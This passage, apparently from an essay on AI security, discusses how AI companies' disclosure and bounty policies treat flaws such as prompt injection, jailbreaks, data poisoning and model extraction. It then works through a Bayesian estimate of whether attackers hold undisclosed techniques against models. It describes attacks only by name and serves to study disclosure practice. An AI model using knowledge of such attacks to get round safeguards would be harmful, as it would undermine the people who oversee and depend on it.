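People who find a flaw without being its victim can report it to the company, if the company accepts reports. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that develop their own large models, 48% mentioned AI flaws.

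Policies that named a particular kind of flaw did not always accept it. The table shows how often they did.

| Flaw | Mentions in policies | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 |
| Data poisoning | 7 | 6 |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |

These numbers are small and leave out all companies whose policies did not name the flaw. Those companies may still act on a report. For example, the maker of the programming tool Cursor has fixed a flaw involving prompt injection, although its policy doesn't mention AI.

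Google excluded jailbreaks from its reward programme, saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. OpenAI considered problems with a model unsuitable for its programme because it could not fix them directly, but it offered another way to report them.

These exclusions do more to leave flaws unrepaired than to keep them secret, because a researcher can still publish a report that a company rejects. They could add to attackers' lead in techniques if the researcher gives up or sells the method to someone who wants to use it. Accepted reports may also leave no public record. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that companies may fix technical flaws quietly, and that some attackers are never detected.

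### How much silence should change the estimate

The public record contains few attacks on models, and none is confirmed to have used a method that researchers did not already know. The more likely a hidden lead would be to leave a trace, the more this record counts against one.

Let p be the probability of a hidden lead before we look at the record, and s the probability that a real lead would leave no public trace. Assume that if there is no lead, silence is certain. After we find silence, the probability of a lead is

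p · s / (p · s + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 30% and s is 70%. Of 1,000 imaginary fields like this one, 300 have a hidden lead and 700 do not. Silence occurs in 210 of the 300 and all of the 700, so the probability of a lead given silence is 210 out of 910, or about 23%. If s is 20%, silence occurs in 60 of the 300, and the probability falls to 60 out of 760, or about 8%.

The inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the true values. The assumption about silence is also a little too strict, because a field without a lead can still produce false alarms. If such a field produced them 10% of the time, the 23% would rise to 25%.

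Under this assumption, silence cannot raise the probability above p, whatever the inputs. Even if a lead never left any trace, the estimate would stay at 30%. Anyone who thinks a lead is likely therefore needs a reason other than secrecy for choosing a high p.

The value of s depends on who holds the secret and how they use it. It is low for a trick used in spam, because many people see spam. An agency that uses a method on a few targets, or only studies it, may leave no trace for years. Outsiders can also misread a trace. The DES tables contained a hidden defence, but many people suspected a hidden weakness because IBM and the NSA would not explain them.

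Secrets are also harder to keep when more people know them. Suppose five groups know the same method, and each independently has a 70% chance of leaving no trace. The chance that none of them leaves a trace is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With the same starting estimate of 30%, finding no trace would reduce the probability of a lead to about 7%. The lack of any trace is therefore fairly strong evidence against a secret method that many criminals share, but only weak evidence against one that a single agency has kept to itself.
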